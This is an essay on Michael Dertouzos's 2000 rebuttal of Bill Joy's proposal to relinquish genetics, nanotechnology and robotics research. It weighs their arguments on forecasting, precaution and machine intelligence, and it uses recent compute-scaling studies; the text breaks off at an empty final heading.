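# Michael Dertouzos's Reply to Bill Joy's Call for Relinquishment (2000)

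## What did Bill Joy propose, and who was Michael Dertouzos?

In April 2000 Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that scientists should give up some research in genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics because it could lead to human extinction. Michael Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), replied that people cannot foresee technologies' effects well enough to decide which technologies to give up, and that nothing then in sight would make computers intelligent.

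Joy made the case in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a long essay in Wired magazine. Dertouzos answered in September 2000 with *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), a column in MIT's magazine, Technology Review. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had set off Joy's worry, wrote a letter in response to the column. Kurzweil also rejected Joy's proposal, but thought Dertouzos was shortsighted about the danger. The magazine printed the letter and Dertouzos's reply together as *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, in the January/February 2001 issue according to the copy that Lovink (2001) sent to the nettime mailing list that February as *Technology, the double-edged sword*. Dertouzos died on August 27, 2001 (MIT News, *MIT colleagues attend Dertouzos funeral in Greece*), decades before Joy and Kurzweil expected intelligent or self-copying machines.

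### Joy's argument

Joy was himself a technologist. As a graduate student at Berkeley he had written a widely used version of the Unix operating system, and he later helped design three microprocessor architectures. By his own account, his worry began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when he heard Kurzweil tell the philosopher John Searle that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, and he was struck that an inventor he respected expected them in the near term. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy then read *Robot*, by Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University, who expected machines to displace humans much as North American mammals had displaced most of South America's marsupials.

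Joy's argument starts from self-replication, the ability of an organism, machine or program to copy itself. He thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he abbreviated to GNR, all shared it. One self-copying robot or microbe can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Joy knew a mild form of the problem from 25 years of work on computer networks. Runaway copying there at worst takes down a machine or a network, but in the physical world it would also do physical damage.

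Joy thought GNR differed from older dangers in how few people it would take to cause a catastrophe. Self-replication alone was not new, since his own list of 20th-century weapons of mass destruction includes biological ones, and germs also copy themselves. But nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programs had tended to need large-scale operations. GNR would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so an individual or a small group could use it. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction," meaning killing on the scale of a state's weapons by people who have only the know-how. He added that companies, not government laboratories, were developing these technologies, and that they stood to make large profits from them but none from publicizing the dangers.

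Joy's worst case for genetics was an engineered plague, which an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory might release. His worst case for nanotechnology was "gray goo", a swarm of tiny self-copying machines that outcompetes living things and destroys the biosphere. He took that scenario from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, which also describes "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost any product cheaply. Conversations with physicists had once persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might never work. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. By the time of the essay, he thought assemblers were quite likely within 20 years.

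Joy's argument about robots relied on the same news. Until 1999 he had believed that Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, might run into physical limits around 2010. Molecular electronics led him to expect it to hold for another 30 years. By 2030, he wrote, manufacturers would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is about 20 doublings in 30 years, or one every 18 months. He thought that much computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that it was then "only a small step" to a robot species, meaning robots that make improved copies of themselves.

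The step from computing power to intelligence, which Dertouzos challenged, has the least support of these. Joy gives a reason to expect faster hardware, but he relies on Kurzweil and Moravec for the claim that such hardware would be enough. He gives no account of the software. He even says that he had never felt he was building an intelligent machine in his own work designing programs and processors, because the results were so fragile.

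Joy's fears could come true without intelligent robots attacking anyone. One passage that troubled him describes people leaving more and more decisions to machines because the machines make better ones, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy read it in Kurzweil's book and learned only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called his actions murderous but still thought the passage needed an answer.

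Joy wrote that changes to complex systems cascade in ways that are hard to predict, and gave the example of antibiotic overuse, which bred resistant bacteria. He did not claim to know exactly what would happen, and he saw this unpredictability as a reason for caution. Dertouzos started from much the same premise but reached the opposite conclusion.

Joy took his estimates of the risk from the philosopher John Leslie, who had put the chance of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and from Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance" of coming through. Joy left out the time span of Leslie's estimate. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996) reports that Leslie was inclined to put the chance of avoiding extinction over the next five centuries at perhaps as high as 70 percent. The reviewer, the Stanford engineer Ronald Bracewell, complained that Leslie had assessed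 a long list of dangers, from asteroids and nuclear war to genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and then declined to combine them mathematically. The 30 percent is therefore one philosopher's overall judgment about every cause of extinction over 500 years, and it is little help in judging how dangerous GNR research was in 2000.

### How relinquishment was to work

Joy considered two alternatives before proposing relinquishment. He rejected leaving Earth because it would abandon most people and the colonists might well take the problem with them. The other alternative was to build defenses, such as Drexler's proposed "active shield", a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy answered that nothing could prevent such a shield from attacking the biosphere itself, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He extended the objection to genetics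 and robotics, saying that defenses there would come too late and have side effects at least as dangerous as the threat. Joy explains how Drexler's shield could do harm, but he gives no example for the other two fields, which is a thin basis for ruling out every defense.

With those alternatives ruled out, Joy called relinquishment "the only realistic alternative". He defined it as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The limit on knowledge was radical because states had banned weapons before, but Joy wanted to restrict the underlying research too. He reasoned that anyone can copy ideas, which, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining. He knew that this conflicted with a long attachment to open inquiry, but argued that common sense required reexamining even that value if unlimited knowledge put everyone in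 danger of extinction.

Joy did not specify how much research would have to stop. He wrote of "certain GNR technologies" but never listed them. He thought people would have to agree on what they wanted and where they were headed before they could see what to give up. Kurzweil took him to mean whole fields such as nanotechnology, which is a possible reading of the essay but not the only one.

Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent. The United States had abandoned their development unilaterally and without preconditions because it reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that invents them arms its enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then turned the policy into treaties. Joy hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons could come next and help build a habit of relinquishment, but the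 past efforts to control them that he described had mostly failed. A plan to put atomic weapons work under an international agency reached the United Nations in June 1946, but no agreement followed, and by 1949 the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

Joy called verifying such a ban difficult but not unsolvable, and he acknowledged that it would be harder for GNR than for nuclear technology. Nuclear technology had split fairly well into civilian and military uses, and atomic tests gave off radioactivity that monitors could measure. GNR has no such split, and companies everywhere would be pursuing it for ordinary commercial reasons, so inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden work from legitimate work and to verify that the forbidden work had stopped. Enforcement would take a regime like the one for biological weapons "on an unprecedented scale", with checks online as well as at physical sites.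 Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy, and thought companies would need new protection for intellectual property before they opened their work to inspection.

Joy also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when colleagues broke it, even at high personal cost. He cited Hans Bethe, a senior physicist of the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop work on nuclear weapons and other weapons of potential mass destruction. As a first step, Joy had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up GNR alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, arms control meetings that began in 1957, which he thought was about 15 years too late.

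Joy's models for relinquishment all concern weapons, which few people outside the military want, but he was asking for restraint over research that might also cure diseases and make fortunes. His essay is more persuasive about why that restraint would be needed than about how to achieve it.

### Dertouzos and the human-centered computer

Dertouzos was an electrical engineer who had spent his career getting technology built. He joined the MIT faculty in 1964 and a decade later took over Project MAC, which the Defense Department had set up at MIT in 1963 to develop time-sharing, a way for many people to use one computer at once. He renamed it the Laboratory for Computer Science and directed it until his death. MIT News credits the laboratory's members and alumni with helping to develop time-shared computers, the Arpanet and RSA encryption. In the 1990s he persuaded Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor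 of the World Wide Web, to come to MIT and lead the consortium that sets the Web's standards.

Dertouzos also made forecasts, which is a little at odds with what he told Joy. In 1980 he described an "Information Marketplace", in which hundreds of millions of networked computers would let people buy, sell and exchange information. In 1976 he had predicted how far home computers would spread by the mid-1990s. MIT's accounts of that prediction differ. The obituary gives the figure as one in every three or four homes, while MIT CSAIL's *Michael Dertouzos*, a memorial by his colleague Victor Zue, gives it as three in four. Zue adds that time invariably proved Dertouzos right, but that judgment should be discounted, like praise in any memorial tribute.

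When Dertouzos wrote the column, his main undertaking was Project Oxygen, which he had presented to general readers in Scientific American's *The Future of Computing (circa 1999)* (1999) as a way of "helping people do more by doing less". Two months before the column, MIT News' *Alliance to develop human-centered computers* (2000) reported that Oxygen had a budget of $50 million over five years, seed money from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, some 250 researchers, and partners that included Hewlett-Packard, Nokia and Philips. The project aimed to make computing power as pervasive as air and to let people talk to machines instead of typing. Speech Technology's *How Speech Makes OXYGEN* describes a handheld device, fixed units in walls and car trunks, and a network to join them. Each speech program answered questions on one narrow subject, such as weather, flights or traffic.

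Dertouzos set out the same program in his book *The Unfinished Revolution* (2001), where he complains that people serve computers when computers should serve people. In the opening chapter, reprinted by ReadingGroupGuides, he is on a flight to Taiwan, trying to make a new laptop accept a card that holds his calendar. Berners-Lee tries for an hour and gives up. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, declines to try. After several more hours, Dertouzos gets it to work by accident and cannot remember how. He wanted to make computers as unobtrusive as electric motors. As Laser Focus World's review, *The road to human-centered computing* (2001), explains, people use the motors in refrigerators and pencil sharpeners without thinking about them.

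Dertouzos draws a moral from this view of the computer as an instrument. In a book excerpt that Kurzweil's own website published in February 2001, Dertouzos (2001, *Finishing the Unfinished Revolution*) writes that the angels and devils are in people, not in machines, and that their ratio is unlikely to change. Joy could have accepted this. He feared that the same small share of devils would be able to do far more damage, which could happen even if the ratio stayed constant. The excerpt also rejects a moratorium on discovery, with much the same argument as the column.

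The program did not depend on intelligent machines, although MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory was a full partner in it. It needed speech and image recognition, which Dertouzos counted as tools for limited jobs. He placed machine learning, by which he meant computers that learn from practice and observation instead of from programmers, outside the "human-centric tool kit". It would take new discoveries, and he saw no basis for predicting whether they would come. In the 2020 he imagined, speech interfaces and automated helpers are everywhere, but users still suffer from what he calls the "fake intelligence fault", the trouble developers cause when they try to make software helpful by making it "intelligent".

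Dertouzos did not rule out the discoveries. He wrote that machine learning, if it succeeded, would produce the ultimate human-centered systems, giving everyone a knowledgeable adviser, with dramatic consequences for all. He guessed that it had a chance of partial success sometime in the 21st century, but said he had no facts to support this. He thought machines that could produce other machines were further off, and advised readers to worry about them exactly as much as they worried about a giant asteroid.

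## If nobody can foresee what a technology will do, is that a reason against giving it up?

Dertouzos thought Joy's proposal required foresight that people do not have. In his MIT Technology Review column, he called it arrogant to suppose that human logic can anticipate the effects of people's actions, and even more arrogant to suppose that human reasoning can determine the course of the universe. He supported this view with a short history of inventions, most of them from his own field.

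Dertouzos claimed that for thousands of innovations, "the early assessment is unrelated to the outcome." In 1963, engineers at MIT built time-shared computers to spread the cost of a $2 million processor over many users. The Pentagon's research agency set up the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, around 1970 so that its contractors would share their machines and it could avoid buying them expensive new ones. Dertouzos wrote that both projects succeeded instead because they let people share information. The Internet's founders wanted to connect separate networks, and he said nobody anticipated that its biggest application would be the Web. Radar began as a tool of war and became essential to air travel, and research on nuclear weapons led to nuclear medicine.

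Dertouzos thought that even hindsight hardly helps people judge a technology. After living with cars and nuclear power for decades, people still cannot say whether either has been good for society on balance. Joy wanted that verdict in advance, so that people could decide which technologies to forgo, and Dertouzos concluded that Joy was asking for judgments nobody can make.

Dertouzos then recalled boasting to an airline employee that he no longer flew with the man's company because of its poor safety record. The man answered that if Dertouzos was fated to die by aircraft, the airplane would find him even in his bed. Dertouzos took this as a reminder to respect forces outside reason. He suggested that people steer science by feeling and faith as well as reason, as they always had, and that they stay ready to stop "when danger is imminent".

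The story works better as a joke about overconfidence than as a premise because, taken literally, it implies that every precaution is pointless, including the vigilance Dertouzos recommends a few paragraphs later.

### How bad is the record?

The history of the Arpanet supports Dertouzos up to a point. In *Making the Unaccountable Internet*, Cooper and Vidan (2022) write that the network's funders did build it for sharing computers, but were disappointed with it in that role. Users had trouble finding the programs they wanted on distant machines and more trouble running them. Laboratories resented giving computer time to strangers. Cooper and Vidan cite the historian Janet Abbate, who found that demand for remote resources fell, leaving the Arpanet in need of a use.

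But the Arpanet's planners had thought of other uses. In a footnote, Cooper and Vidan list the aims of the original proposal, which include a message service and scientific communication as well as sharing programs and data. J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor went much further in *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), written while the Arpanet was still a plan for linking 14 computers. They predicted that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face. They expected online communities based on common interests instead of location, with encyclopedias, catalogs and investment advice over the network. They also saw that the effect on society would depend on whether being online was a privilege or a right.

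Time-sharing is a similar case. According to MIT Technology Review's *Community Access* (2008), Robert Fano, who organized MIT's time-sharing project in 1963, thought the computer's real potential lay in helping people collaborate. The evidence is an essay he wrote in 1970, after years of watching people use the system, so it may partly reflect hindsight. He also recalled that the system became a store of the community's knowledge with "unbelievable" speed. Still, while building the technology he also forecast harm from it, warning in the 1970 essay that computers could concentrate power in large organizations and threaten individual freedom.

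So the early assessments were incomplete, but they were related to the outcome. Dertouzos's other examples are weaker still. Radar detects aircraft in peacetime, as it did in wartime. The physicists who built the atomic bomb were right to expect a bomb, even though nuclear medicine came later.

A better version of his argument would be that somebody usually foresees what happens, but nobody can tell in advance whom to believe. Licklider and Taylor also predicted, perhaps jokingly, that computer networks would end unemployment forever because everyone would be needed to debug the software. Nick Bostrom retells a more serious case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech,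 went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A government deciding that month whether to restrict nuclear physics would probably have asked Rutherford.

Dertouzos himself made forecasts for a living, and they went beyond home computers and online markets. According to an editorial that MIT Technology Review ran after his death, the editor once asked him over lunch what a magazine about innovation should cover. He answered "The Three Queens", meaning information technology, biotechnology and nanotechnology, which is close to Joy's list. In his rejoinder to Kurzweil, Dertouzos said his method was to combine the wildest technical ideas he could imagine with his best sense of what people would find useful, then build whatever met both tests. He wrote that this had served him well for 30 years, "though not flawlessly".

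Dertouzos could have replied that picking out a promising field is easier than predicting what society will do with it, which seems right. But Joy also needed only to pick out the technologies whose products might copy themselves and do irreparable damage, not to make a full prediction.

For the same reason, the point about hindsight does not answer Joy's argument. Cars are hard to judge because they do much good and much harm, and people weigh the two differently. Human extinction requires no such weighing. Joy had to show that extinction was a real possibility, which is difficult, but he did not have to settle whether genetics would be good for society overall.

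### What Joy had asked for

When Dertouzos quoted Joy's definition of relinquishment, he kept the part about limiting knowledge but left out the words that confined the proposal to technologies "that are too dangerous". Readers of the column could still see that Joy feared mass destruction and meant only "certain kinds" of knowledge, so the omission did not reverse Joy's meaning, but it removed the test that was supposed to decide which research would stop.

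The omission matters more a few paragraphs later, when Dertouzos asks whether people should stop research altogether because they cannot see where they are headed. He does not attribute this idea to Joy, who had not proposed it. But the airline story is an answer to this question rather than to Joy's, which is much harder. Stopping all research would certainly give up enormous benefits to avoid dangers that may not exist, whereas stopping a few lines of work might give up little. Joy was partly to blame for the confusion, because he never listed the lines of work he had in mind.

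The charge that Joy relied on reason alone is also doubtful. His grandmother, a nurse for almost 70 years, opposed the overuse of antibiotics out of common sense, and he thought such common sense is often right before the scientific evidence comes in. He wrote that she would probably find it "greatly arrogant" to design a robot species to replace humanity when people have so much trouble making simple things work. Both men accused the other side of arrogance, Joy because it assumed that people could control what they built, and Dertouzos because it assumed that they could foresee what it would do. Joy also drew on the Dalai Lama's teaching that people need compassion and a sense of universal responsibility more than further material progress. Near the end of his essay, he based his optimism on the human capacity for caring.

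Dertouzos meant his appeal to feeling and faith seriously. MIT News quotes him telling an interviewer that separating technology from humanism 300 years ago had been "a big mistake", and the editorial after his death traces his concern for human needs partly to his religious beliefs. But he did not explain how feeling or faith would help anyone decide a particular case. Joy felt uneasy about intelligent robots and wanted to hold back, while Dertouzos had faith in people and wanted to go on. If both were using their full humanity, as Dertouzos recommended, somebody still had to judge between them, and it is hard to see how to do that without giving reasons.

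### Waiting until danger is imminent

Joy agreed that people cannot foresee the effects of technology, but took this as a reason for caution. His examples included antibiotics and DDT. People sprayed DDT to wipe out malarial mosquitoes, but the mosquitoes became resistant to it. Malaria parasites also became resistant to drugs.

Unpredictability alone supports neither Dertouzos nor Joy, because a surprise can be good or bad. Dertouzos's examples are mostly welcome surprises, such as the Web and nuclear medicine, and people could have given up any of the technologies he names. A society that regrets its cars can restrict them, but Joy was writing about organisms and machines that would keep copying themselves after everyone regretted them.

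Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one by luck rather than careful policy, and that people can invent but "cannot un-invent". He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, and Dertouzos's history doesn't show whether it does. Anyone who looks back over the history of technology lives in a civilization that has not yet drawn a black ball, so the record would look reassuring even if the urn held several.

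Dertouzos wanted people to wait and find out whether there was more to the fears than imagination, and to stop when danger was imminent. But recognizing imminent danger also requires a forecast, and if people are as bad at forecasting as he believed, they may not stop in time. He might have answered that short-term forecasts are easier than long-term ones, as with the weather, and that an imminent danger gives signs that a distant one does not. This is a reasonable answer wherever danger builds up slowly.

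Joy warned that the last step toward uncontrolled self-replication "could come suddenly", like the cloning of a mammal, which had surprised people a few years earlier. He wanted people to act before the danger was obvious, because if they waited until the last moment, they might lose the chance. Bostrom argued more generally in *Existential Risks* (2002) that societies learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an error that ends humanity. He also argued that people have to act on their best current estimate of a risk, even if the danger later turns out never to have existed. On that view, not knowing whether a technology is dangerous is a reason to treat it as risky.

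However, Bostrom's alternative requires foresight, which Dertouzos said people lack. If Dertouzos was right, Bostrom's argument shows how much trouble humanity is in, but it doesn't show that a ban would solve the problem.

The Manhattan Project offers evidence about both halves of the rule, recognizing danger and stopping. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller calculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy reports that a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. The physicists had recognized a possible danger by reasoning, in time to check it. Stopping was harder. After Germany surrendered, some of the physicists thought the work should perhaps end, since they had begun it because they feared Hitler would get the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer argued for continuing, and the project continued. Joy attributed this mainly to momentum, because the first test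 was so close. People may be least willing to stop when, under Dertouzos's rule, they should.

The disagreement can be put as a small calculation. Neither man made it, and the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that continued research carries a chance *p* of irreversible harm, that the harm would amount to a loss *L*, and that there is a chance *w* of a warning early enough for people to stop. Waiting then leaves an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *w*) × *L*. Let *e* be the share of that remaining risk which relinquishment would remove, and *B* the benefits that people would give up. Relinquishment is worth it if

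*e* × *p* × (1 − *w*) × *L* > *B*.

Suppose *pL* = 10, *B* = 3, and relinquishment works perfectly, so that *e* = 1. If the chance of a timely warning is 0.9, relinquishment prevents an expected loss of 1, which is less than *B*, so waiting is better. If the chance is 0.5, it prevents an expected loss of 5, which is more than *B*, so relinquishment is better. The two options are equally good when the chance is 0.7. But if relinquishment removes only half the risk, then with a warning chance of 0.5 it prevents an expected loss of 2.5, and waiting is better again.

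Joy thought that *L* was as large as a loss can be and that *w* was small. Dertouzos's advice to wait makes sense if *w* is large, but he gave no reason to think so. He would certainly have denied that anyone could know *p*. This is a serious objection, because when the possible loss is human extinction, even a tiny *p* can outweigh any benefit, and anyone can demand an end to almost any research by imagining a catastrophe it might cause. Dertouzos wanted a clear line between what people imagine and what is likely, and Joy needed one too. But not knowing *p* does not make it zero, and a decision to continue the research also depends on a guess about it.

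The best defense of Dertouzos concerns *e*. If nobody can predict what a technology will do, nobody can be confident about the effects of banning it either. Bostrom, who takes the danger far more seriously than Dertouzos did, imagines that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough to make an atomic bomb, and that the American government had tried to hide this by closing down research in nuclear physics. Physicists would have wondered what the government was afraid of, and some of them would have worked out the secret that the ban was meant to keep. A restriction on knowledge can also stop research that would have led to a defense or shown that the danger was never real.

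Dertouzos hinted at this defense when he warned that nature may react unpredictably to grand strategies to "regulate the ozone problem". Yet chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, which were common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer has begun to recover. People identified a harmful technology by reasoning about it and then gave it up, with roughly the results they expected. This was easier than what Joy proposed, because manufacturers could find substitutes and nobody had to stop studying chemistry. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that people cannot make such judgments.

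### The college laboratory and the axe

In the letter that opened his exchange with Dertouzos, Kurzweil called the difficulty of anticipating a technology's effects "irrelevant". He wrote that new technologies were giving individuals more power, including the power to destroy. If every college biotechnology laboratory could make self-replicating pathogens, people could see the danger without foreseeing all the other uses of biotechnology.

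The most damaging reply to the forecasting argument separates what a technology makes possible from what people will eventually do with it. Dertouzos's examples all concern eventual uses. In 1963, engineers knew quite well what time-sharing machines could do, even though nobody knew what time-sharing would be for. Joy's case rests mostly on capabilities, so it requires less foresight than Dertouzos assumed.

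Giving up dangerous research still requires some foresight. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They modified mousepox, a virus that does not infect people, and accidentally produced a strain that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. Bostrom notes that scientists suspected a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier, and that the work was soon published. The result supports Dertouzos's premise that nobody can foresee what a technology will do, although here the surprise was unwelcome. It also raises a problem for Joy, because few people listing research too dangerous to pursue would have included a mouse contraceptive. To catch such a project in advance, they would have had to restrict a large part of virology.

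Dertouzos never answered the example of the college laboratory directly. He restated his conclusion more mildly, saying that people should not relinquish a technology "based strictly on reason", and turned to the people who use technology. Kurzweil had called technology a double-edged sword, but Dertouzos preferred to compare it to an axe, which can build a house or cut off an enemy's head depending on who holds it. He asserted, as he also did in his book, that the ratio of good to evil people is constant. He inferred that the ratio of good to evil uses stays constant too, so progress would not automatically cause evil to engulf humanity.

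Dertouzos offered no evidence for the ratio, and even a constant one would not answer Joy and Kurzweil's worry about how many people could use a technology and how much damage each could do. If one person in a million is a murderer, the police can deal with those who have axes, but one with a contagious pathogen could start an epidemic. Bostrom calls the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". The ratio also leaves out accidents, such as the one with mousepox.

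The editorial in MIT Technology Review returned to Dertouzos's theme after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which came two weeks after his death. As a tribute to him, the editor wrote that a Boeing 767 can be reliable transport or a suicide bomb, and that what people make of technology depends on what is in their hearts. But 19 hijackers were able to kill nearly 3,000 people that day because they had airliners. Governments responded by protecting cockpits and screening passengers more closely, and people kept flying. Dertouzos's preference for keeping a technology and guarding against its misuse is easy to defend when the damage is on that scale and then stops.

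In the rejoinder, Dertouzos did agree with Kurzweil on safeguards such as ethical guidelines, regulation, technological "immune responses" to specific threats, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He called these partial remedies because they too are products of reason, which had repeatedly failed to predict where technologies would go. Yet each of them requires somebody to decide in advance which uses are dangerous, and Dertouzos was willing to let people make that decision imperfectly. He might have justified accepting these safeguards but not relinquishment by pointing out that people can correct a bad regulation as they learn more, whereas a ban on research prevents the learning. That would be a real difference if the ban were permanent, but a government can also lift a ban, while it cannot undo the release of a pathogen.

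## Was Dertouzos right that faster machines would not become smarter?

Dertouzos also disputed Joy's view that the computers of 2030 would be powerful enough to make an intelligent robot possible. In his MIT Technology Review column, he answered that chips do not get smarter just by getting faster, "let alone lead to self-replication". He wrote that people do not get brighter by moving their arms faster either.

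The joke about arms shows only that speed is not enough. A fast computer could still become intelligent if somebody worked out how to program it, so Dertouzos also had to claim that nobody was close. He wrote that the computers of 2000 were not intelligent in the normal sense, despite the excitement about "intelligent agents" (programs that carry out errands for their users), and that researchers could not see the critical technologies that would make them so "on the research horizon". He asked people to distinguish clearly between what they imagine and what is likely, and called blurring the two "tantamount to quackery".

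Dertouzos found the weakest step in Joy's case. But his claim about the research horizon is a forecast, and a few paragraphs earlier he argued that people can seldom tell where technology is heading. If he was right about that, their failure to see intelligent machines coming is poor evidence that none are coming.

### Kurzweil's reply

In his exchange with Dertouzos, Kurzweil responded to the sentence about faster chips by writing that machines were already getting smarter. He had recently talked with someone who spoke only German, using a system that recognized his English speech, translated it into spoken German, and did the same in reverse. He said the system was not perfect, but that nobody could have built it a few years earlier. He added that a machine does not need human-level intelligence to be dangerous.

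Joy's better example was computer viruses. Dertouzos's phrase "let alone" implies that self-replication is harder than intelligence, yet viruses copy themselves with hardly any intelligence. Dertouzos did not answer this point. However, a virus relies on computers that people have already built, while Joy's robots would have to manufacture their own bodies, so viruses do not prove that a robot species is near.

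Kurzweil argued more broadly that people forecast badly because they take an "intuitive linear" view, assuming that change will continue at the pace they are used to. He preferred a "historical exponential" view, in which technology advances at least exponentially and the rate of growth itself rises. He called this the law of accelerating returns, cited trends in computation, communication, brain scanning, miniaturization and biotechnology, and said it would hold even if Moore's law did not.

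He estimated that the pace of major shifts was doubling about every decade, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the old rate. He did not show his calculation, but the figure is about right if each decade counts at the pace reached by its end. The first decade then brings 20 years' worth of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. Counting each decade at its starting pace gives half as much. The bigger problem is that progress has no agreed unit. We can count the transistors on a chip, but we have no agreed way to combine improvements in chips and vaccines into one total.

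### What Dertouzos conceded

Dertouzos accepted that the number of transistors on a chip had grown exponentially and would keep growing for a while. But people use the chips, he wrote, "and that's where exponential change stops". Human needs for food, shelter and care had not changed in thousands of years. He asked whether word processors running on millions of transistors had helped anyone write better than Socrates, Descartes or Lao Tzu. (Socrates, as it happens, left no writings.)

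This is a good argument about benefits. It explains why a computer a thousand times faster may not make its owner's life much better, as Dertouzos complained in his book. But it has little to do with whether machines can become intelligent, and even less with whether they can do harm, since something can do harm without meeting anybody's needs, as a pathogen does.

He answered more directly on speech translation. MIT systems built by his colleague Victor Zue could understand spoken English, Spanish and Mandarin, but only in restricted contexts such as weather or flight booking. Dertouzos did not count that as intelligence, which he said conventionally centers on the ability to reason, "even imperfectly, using common sense". He objected to applying the word to every program that mimics "a tiny corner of human behavior".

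Then he wrote that nobody had any basis for saying whether machines would achieve intelligence. He considered either answer a belief, which was fine as long as people admitted it. He thought the honest position was "we don't know", and he found that exciting.

This is much weaker than the column, in which Dertouzos gave Kurzweil's intelligent machines as an example of fears that may turn into mirages and talked of quackery. The two are consistent as a complaint about Kurzweil's confidence, because someone who doesn't know whether a thing will happen can fairly object when others tell the public that it is likely or inevitable. They are less effective as an answer to Joy, whose argument required only that intelligent machines be a serious possibility, and "We don't know" leaves that possibility open.

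### Did more computing make machines smarter?

Faster hardware did make machines smarter, though not by itself. Most current AI systems are neural networks. Developers train a network by adjusting up to billions of numbers in it until its outputs fit a large set of examples, rather than by writing out rules. They call the number of arithmetic operations this takes "training compute". The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for notable models has grown by about 4.4 times a year since 2010. It lists a 2010 language model from Johns Hopkins University at about 5 × 10^16 operations and Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26, roughly nine billion times as many.

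Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to estimate how much of the improvement came from this growth. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to compute. The top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while better methods shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

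They also found that ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model that gets half the questions right would get about 69 percent right with ten times the compute. In this sense more computing does make a machine smarter, but a gain of this size takes a tenfold increase.

The comparison with arms fails here because waving an arm faster teaches nobody anything. Practice would be a closer comparison, since a network that goes through more examples, with more numbers to adjust, usually gives better answers.

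Dertouzos's claim is easier to defend if he meant only that faster chips alone would not make machines smarter. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by only 49 percent a year since 2023. Developers got most of the increase in compute by spending more, running more chips in parallel and training for longer. A company has to believe that a bigger network will be better before it spends that much.

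Methods mattered too, though researchers disagree about how much. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed known improvements from small models one at a time and measured the effect. Even after they added other researchers' estimates for the improvements they could not test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

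They concluded that most of the missing gains appear only in large models. The main source was the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They extrapolated to about 10^22 operations, which was on trend for a notable model in 2023, and found that the switch gave a gain of about 350-fold and all the improvements together about 3,360-fold. These figures are shaky because, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

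If the pattern holds, neither Joy nor Dertouzos was quite right, because the most important method needed a lot of computing power to show its full value. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests, alternatively, that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they were working at large scale. With computing power fixed, they might have found methods that got more out of small machines.

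Better data may have mattered more than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's public training recipe with each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on every combination. The newer data contributed a factor of 12 and the newer recipes a factor of 3.7. They caution that the recipes probably helped most by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which a small experiment cannot measure.

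None of these studies properly covers the latest change in method, the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason in this way.

### What was on the horizon in 2000

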